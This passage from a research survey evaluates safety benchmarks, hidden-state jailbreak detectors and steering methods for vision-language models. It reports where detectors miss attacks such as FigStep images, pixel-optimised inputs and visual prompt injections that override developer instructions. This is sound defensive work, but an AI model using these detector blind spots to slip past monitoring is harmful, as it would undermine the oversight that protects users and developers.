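Their training experiment is more convincing. They built VLSBench, a set of 2,241 dangerous image-text pairs whose text GPT-4o had rewritten to sound harmless, and then compared safety training on text alone with safety training that included images. An answer counted as safe on VLSBench if it refused or gave a warning. The percentages of safe answers were:

| Model and safety training | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
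|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none added | 50.6 | 25.3 | 6.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, text only | 96.4 | 99.6 | 14.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, with images | 99.2 | 96.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none added | 87.2 | 77.5 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, text only | 98.8 | 99.9 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, with images | 100.0 | 99.2 | 78.4 |

After training on text alone, LLaVA looked almost perfectly safe on the two leaky benchmarks but still failed on 86 percent of VLSBench. In Qwen2-VL, much of the benefit of text-only training carried over to VLSBench, so the method does not fail this badly in every model.

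The SafeBench result seems to contradict Zong and colleagues, who found that text-only training barely helped LLaVA on FigStep. The difference is probably due to the text prompts. In the SafeBench example that Hu and colleagues show, the prompt repeats the request printed in the picture, whereas in FigStep the request normally appears only in the picture. Two tests that use the same pictures can therefore measure different abilities.

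VLSBench, like the SIUO benchmark of combined hazards, contains only dangerous cases. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt raised LLaVA's score from 6.6 to 44.5 percent on a sample of 500 cases, more than any of the training methods achieved on the full set. The instruction may have made the model attend to the pictures or just warn about everything. On another sample of 200 cases, Qwen2-VL's score rose from 16.0 to 29.5 percent when the researchers removed the pictures. The remaining text was supposed to be harmless, so some of these "safe" answers may have only pointed out that there was no picture.

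An auditor can guard against both problems by sending each request with its original picture, with no picture, and with a copy of the picture that has the danger edited out. Caution that appears only with the original is good evidence that the model used the picture.

### Reading refusal from the hidden states

A detector that reads hidden states can check every request as it arrives, before the model starts to answer, whereas benchmarks cover only requests written in advance. In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a detector that needs no additional training of the model.

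They began by collecting words, such as "sorry", that models use when refusing harmful requests with images. They then applied the logit lens to the final token and looked at the five highest-scoring words at each layer. They added any that related to refusal to the list and repeated the search until they found no new ones. The published list has 20 entries. From it they made a refusal vector **r**, which has a 1 for each listed word and a 0 for every other word in the model's vocabulary.

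For a new request, the logit lens gives a vector **z** of word scores at each layer *l*. The layer's refusal score is its cosine similarity with the refusal vector:

$$F_l = \frac{\mathbf{z}_l \cdot \mathbf{r}}{\lVert \mathbf{z}_l \rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert}.$$

For example, if a vocabulary has four words, "sorry", "illegal", "sure" and "cake", and the first two are on the list, then **r** = (1, 1, 0, 0). A layer with word scores (4, 4, 2, 0) gets 8/(6 × 1.41) = 0.94, and one with (0, 2, 4, 4) gets 0.24.

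Some layers separate safe from unsafe requests better than others. To find them, Jiang and colleagues calculated the difference between the average score of six unsafe examples and that of six safe examples at every layer. They kept the range between the first and last layers where this difference was larger than in the model's final layer, which was layers 16 to 29 in LLaVA-1.6-7B. The detector calculates the area under the curve of a request's scores across this range and flags the request if the area exceeds a threshold.

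The table compares it with three alternatives by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request gets a higher score than a random harmless one.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.6, MM-SafetyBench | LLaVA-1.6, FigStep images | Qwen-VL, MM-SafetyBench | Qwen-VL, FigStep images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.910 | 0.764 |
| GradSafe (reads gradients) | 0.889 | 0.760 | 0.812 | 0.692 |
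| GPT-4V as judge | 0.854 | 0.721 | 0.771 | 0.645 |
| Perplexity | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.737 | 0.612 |

HiddenDetect did best everywhere, but the perplexity result in the last row is a reason for caution. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, not how harmful it is, yet it reached 0.825 on MM-SafetyBench, so the harmful and harmless requests must have differed in style. All the harmless requests with images came from a single benchmark, MM-Vet, so a detector could score well partly by recognising which benchmark a request came from.

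The word list also does not separate recognising harm from refusing. It contains "sorry" and "unfortunately", which begin refusals, but also "illegal", "deadly" and "warning", which describe danger. A high score could mean that the model is about to refuse or only that it represents something dangerous.

The layers that HiddenDetect reads seem to influence refusal. When Jiang and colleagues multiplied the weights of layers 16 to 29 by 1.2, LLaVA refused 49 harmless requests containing suspicious words, up from 33. They also found that during attacks, especially those with generated images, the refusal signal was weaker and peaked later. They attribute the delay to the extra processing needed to convert images into something like text, but they did not test this separately.

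### Detectors on unfamiliar attacks

AUROC covers all possible thresholds, but a working detector has to use one. In *From “Sure” to “Sorry”*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed each detector to flag at most 5 percent of harmless requests. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, HiddenDetect then caught 33.5 percent of attacks from JailBreakV, 55.2 percent from FigStep and 34.0 percent of attacks with optimised pixel changes. The test was also harder because it included only successful attacks, on which a signal based on refusal words is likely to be weakest. These are also the attacks a detector most needs to catch.

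Even a 5 percent false-alarm rate can be too high. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 1,000 of them are attacks. At that rate, a detector that catches 55.2 percent of the attacks will flag 552 attacks and about 50,000 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 90 will be correct.

Gan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of single layers. At nearly every layer, the classifiers were close to 100 percent accurate on the kinds of attacks and harmless requests used in training. On unfamiliar kinds, worst-case accuracy was below 80 percent at every layer of Janus-Pro, the model they plot. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that detectors trained on specific attacks fail to generalise.

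The solution that Gan and colleagues propose starts from attacks that have worked and looks for the parts of the hidden state that allow them to. For the output **o** of a layer, they learn a mask **m** of values between 0 and 1 by minimising

$$\lambda \lVert \mathbf{m} \rVert_1 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}\big((1-\mathbf{m}) \odot \mathbf{o}\big).$$

A mask value of 1 switches off the corresponding number in the hidden state. The first term keeps the mask small, and the second is low when the masked model starts its response with a word such as "Sorry". A classifier then takes as input only the numbers from several layers that have high mask values.

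At the same 5 percent limit, this detector caught 94.2 percent of the attacks with optimised pixel changes on LLaVA when trained on JailBreakV, but only 52.4 percent when trained on FigStep. The version trained on JailBreakV also caught every FigStep attack, but these were not really unfamiliar, because JailBreakV includes attacks of that type. How well a detector generalises evidently depends on the variety of attacks in its training data as well as on where in the model it reads internal signals.

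In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) found that detectors trained only on harmless inputs tend to flag new kinds of harmless input as attacks. Their own detector compares each input with both harmful and harmless examples.

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) uses a simpler comparison of the same sort. Its detector stores hidden states from about 65,000 labelled examples. For a new request, it finds the *k* most similar stored states at each layer, calculates what fraction came from attacks, and averages the fractions over a range of layers to get a score. With two layers and *k* = 5, for example, if 4 of the 5 states came from attacks at one layer and 2 of the 5 at the other, the score is 0.6.

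They tested it on attack collections left out of its training data, including visual prompt injections, which are pictures containing instructions meant to override those of the developer. They set the thresholds on separate validation data so that at most one harmless request in 1,000 would trigger an alarm. The results for images were:

| Detector | FigStep attacks missed | Visual injections missed | Harmless images flagged |
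|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5-Vision | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| SALLIE on Gemma-3-4B | 24% | 32% | 0% |
| HiddenDetect on LLaVA-1.6-7B | 100% | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 33% | 23% | 0.2% |

HiddenDetect missed every FigStep image in this test, although its AUROC on FigStep had been 0.846. Both results are possible because attacks that usually score higher than harmless requests can still fall below a threshold that almost no harmless request exceeds.

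On Phi-3.5, SALLIE caught all 646 visual attacks, but it also flagged 49 of 460 harmless images, over 100 times the false-alarm rate allowed on the validation data. An auditor evidently can't rely on a false-alarm rate measured on one set of harmless images to predict the rate on another.

When a detector flags nothing, that is weak evidence that the model contains no information that could reveal an attack. On Gemma-3, SALLIE missed 1 percent of the injections from one collection but all 140 from another, called Astra. The information needed to detect Astra was in the model. When Azov and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all positions instead of using only the final token, the detector caught 76 percent of the Astra attacks, but it also flagged more than 80 percent of harmless text requests.

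An auditor who trains a detector only once may also misjudge it, because its performance can vary between training runs. Azov and colleagues reimplemented the detector by Hua and colleagues and trained it three times on Gemma-3 with different random seeds. On text, the three versions scored 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

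GPT-4.1 mini, which judged the inputs without access to hidden states, had the best overall balance between catching attacks and passing harmless requests. Hidden states can make detection faster and cheaper but don't necessarily make it more accurate.

### Four measures of an internal signal

A detector can find a signal that has no influence on the model's answers. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting four measures of a safety signal alongside ordinary test scores. Detectability is how well a probe can read the signal. Cross-modal specificity is how much the signal depends on the image and text together. Intervention sensitivity is how much the signal responds when researchers edit the hidden state, and selectivity is whether they can make that edit without affecting how the model handles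 harmless inputs.

They applied these measures to LlavaGuard, a VLM trained to classify unsafe images, and Qwen3.5-9B, a general model. Their probes classified inputs as harmless, openly toxic or implicitly toxic, where implicit toxicity comes from the combination of image and text.

LlavaGuard's probe was 91.3 percent accurate when the researchers split the examples into training and test data at random. When they kept each group of related examples on one side of the split, its accuracy fell to 33.4 percent, about what guessing would give with three equally common classes. The probe had apparently learned features of the groups. Qwen3.5's probe stayed accurate, with 87.7 percent on the random split and 88.2 percent on held-out groups.

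However, Qwen3.5's probe barely measured the interaction between image and text. For implicitly toxic inputs, it gave the correct class an average probability of 0.812 with both image and text, and 0.824 with text alone. This is the internal counterpart of visual leakage, since a probe can be accurate on unfamiliar examples while using almost no information from the image.

To isolate the interaction, Park and colleagues ran each input three times, as a pair, as an image alone and as text alone, and calculated

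$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{pair}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{image}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{text}} + \boldsymbol{\mu},$$

where **μ** is the average hidden state for harmless pairs and serves as a baseline. Suppose the baseline for one number in the hidden state is 2, and that the image alone gives 3 and the text alone 4. If the two effects simply add up, the pair gives 5 and the remainder is 5 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 0. If the pair gives 10, the remainder is 5, which neither input explains by itself.

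In LlavaGuard, a probe trained on this remainder was 98.4 percent accurate on held-out groups, and its score for implicit toxicity fell from 0.862 to 0.017 when the image was removed. LlavaGuard's hidden states therefore contain a signal that depends on the combination of image and text, which the ordinary probe had not detected. In Qwen3.5, a probe trained on the remainder was only 64.2 percent accurate, and its score again did not fall when the image was removed.

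### Why a readable signal may not be a usable control

For the other two measures, Park and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 24 of each model. They ranked its features by how strongly each responded to the combination of image and text, and set the top *k* to zero. A separate classifier then estimated each input's class from the features. The table shows the average probability it assigned to "implicitly toxic" for toxic inputs, which should fall, and to "harmless" for harmless inputs, which should stay high.

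| Features set to zero | LlavaGuard, toxic inputs | LlavaGuard, harmless inputs | Qwen3.5, toxic inputs | Qwen3.5, harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 82.6 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 99.4 | 91.9 | 80.2 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 12.3 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.8 | 0.1 |
| 128 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62.1 | 38.0 |

In LlavaGuard, removing four to eight features eliminated the toxic signal and left harmless inputs unaffected, but removing one or 16 made the classifier label harmless inputs as openly toxic. No setting worked in Qwen3.5, because small edits left the toxic signal in place and larger ones ruined the classification of harmless inputs before they removed the signal.

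A signal can be easy to read but hard to control. Suppose harmful inputs give the hidden state (6, 6) and harmless ones (1, 1), and later layers respond to whichever number is larger. A probe can read the harm from either number. But lowering the first number to 1 gives (1, 6), and the later layers respond as before because the second number still carries the signal. Setting both to zero removes the signal, but harmless inputs use the same two numbers, so they move to (0, 0), a state the later layers have never received. Either redundancy or shared use could explain the result for Qwen3.5, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

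The ranking was also a poor guide to which features to edit. The highest-ranked feature in LlavaGuard had no measurable effect because the classifier didn't use it. Removing another high-ranked feature destroyed the harmless class, while removing one from further down the list suppressed the toxic signal cleanly.

These edits are a limited test of the model itself. The researchers changed the features that their own classifier uses and then measured that classifier's output, so a large effect was likely. A more important test is whether the model's answers change. When Park and colleagues removed the selected directions from LlavaGuard as it generated answers, the share of unsafe answers to 200 harmless-looking but dangerous pairs fell from 95.5 to 92.0 percent according to GPT-5.2, and from 91.0 to 83.5 percent according to Claude Sonnet 4.5. These drops amount to 7 and 15 fewer unsafe answers,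 and 7 could easily be chance. The edit abolished the signal in the classifier but left most of the unsafe behaviour in place.

### Control with a dictionary of concepts

*Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect on answers. Its method, DACO, starts with about 15,000 concepts from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. For each concept, the researchers found captioned pictures that match it and others that don't, and took the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. A second model sorted the concepts into desirable and undesirable.

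A sparse autoencoder is initialized with these vectors and adjusts them during training. DACO labels a feature undesirable if it lies close to the average of the most undesirable concepts, and desirable if it lies close to the average of the most desirable ones. While the model generates text, DACO cancels the undesirable features that are active and adds a fixed amount of the desirable ones.

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of safe answers on MM-SafetyBench rose from 44.2 to 99.0 percent as scored by one automatic judge and from 65.2 to 98.4 percent as scored by another. On JailBreakV, it rose from 56.4 to 90.3 percent with the first judge and from 54.3 to 84.1 percent with the second. Accuracy on MMMU fell slightly, from 54.6 to 52.1 percent, and over-refusal on MOSSBench rose slightly, from 9 to 11 percent. Over-refusal was 18 percent when the researchers added and subtracted concept vectors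 directly.

By Park and colleagues' standards, DACO is sensitive and reasonably selective. The two studies tested different models and different kinds of control, so they don't contradict each other. Park and colleagues tried to remove one narrow signal that depends on an image and its text together. DACO adjusts many features at once to make the model safer, partly by adding desirable ones, and could succeed without affecting the mechanism that failed.

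The choice of tests also matters. Hu and colleagues found visual leakage, where the text already reveals the harm in the image, in JailBreakV and other benchmarks, so DACO's gains on JailBreakV may come mainly from harmful text. MM-SafetyBench is better evidence about images because most of its harmful content is visual. Luo and colleagues did not test whether the features they changed depend on the combination of image and text.

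The labels are also approximate. For one adversarial request, the concepts nearest to the most active features included "criminal record" and "aggressiveness", but also "franchise" and "quotation". DACO can be a useful safeguard even if such labels are wrong, but an auditor couldn't use wrong labels to explain why the model had become safer.

### Access to the model

All of these internal methods require access to the model's hidden states. Gan and colleagues also need gradients to train their masks, and Park and colleagues need to edit the hidden states while the model runs. Outsiders usually have this access only with open models. Park and colleagues say their measures can't be applied directly to models that only return answers, unless the provider offers a way to run diagnostics.

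Azov and colleagues suggest that an open model could screen requests before they reach a closed one, but they have not tested this. Such a screen would measure how the open model represents a request, and the closed model might represent it differently. In their own results, such differences were large enough that the same method caught every Astra injection with Phi-3.5 and none with Gemma-3.

Methods transfer between models better than measurements do. When Azov and colleagues applied SALLIE to Gemma-4-E2B, a model they had not used to choose its main settings, SALLIE caught 623 of 646 visual attacks with three false alarms. But they had to store new hidden states from Gemma-4 and set a new threshold. An auditor can therefore learn from an experiment on an open model what to look for in a closed one, but someone with access to the closed model's internals still has to take the measurements.

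Without that access, an auditor can still run part of Park and colleagues' programme using only the model's answers. The auditor can send a request with its picture, without it, and with an edited version of it, then compare the answers. This tests whether the model's behaviour depends on the combination of request and picture, but it can't show where in the network that dependence arises.

### Statements that the evidence supports

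Even a perfect result leaves room for failures. If a detector misses none of *n* attacks, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its true miss rate is

$$1 - 0.025^{1/n}.$$

This limit is 0.57 percent for the 646 visual attacks that SALLIE caught with Phi-3.5. It applies only to attacks drawn from the same sources, and someone trying to evade the detector won't draw from them.

No single kind of evidence justifies a general statement that a model handles images safely. Each can support a narrower one:

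| Evidence | Access needed | Statement an auditor can make |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Answers | The model refused or warned at this rate on these requests, with this system prompt. |
| Same request with the picture present, absent and edited | Answers | The picture changed the model's behaviour in this share of cases. |
| Probe or detector tested on unfamiliar sources | Hidden states | This layer contains information that separates these attacks from these harmless requests, with this many misses and false alarms. |
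| Edit compared with a random edit of the same size | Ability to change hidden states | This part of the hidden state affects the answers to these requests, at this cost to harmless ones. |
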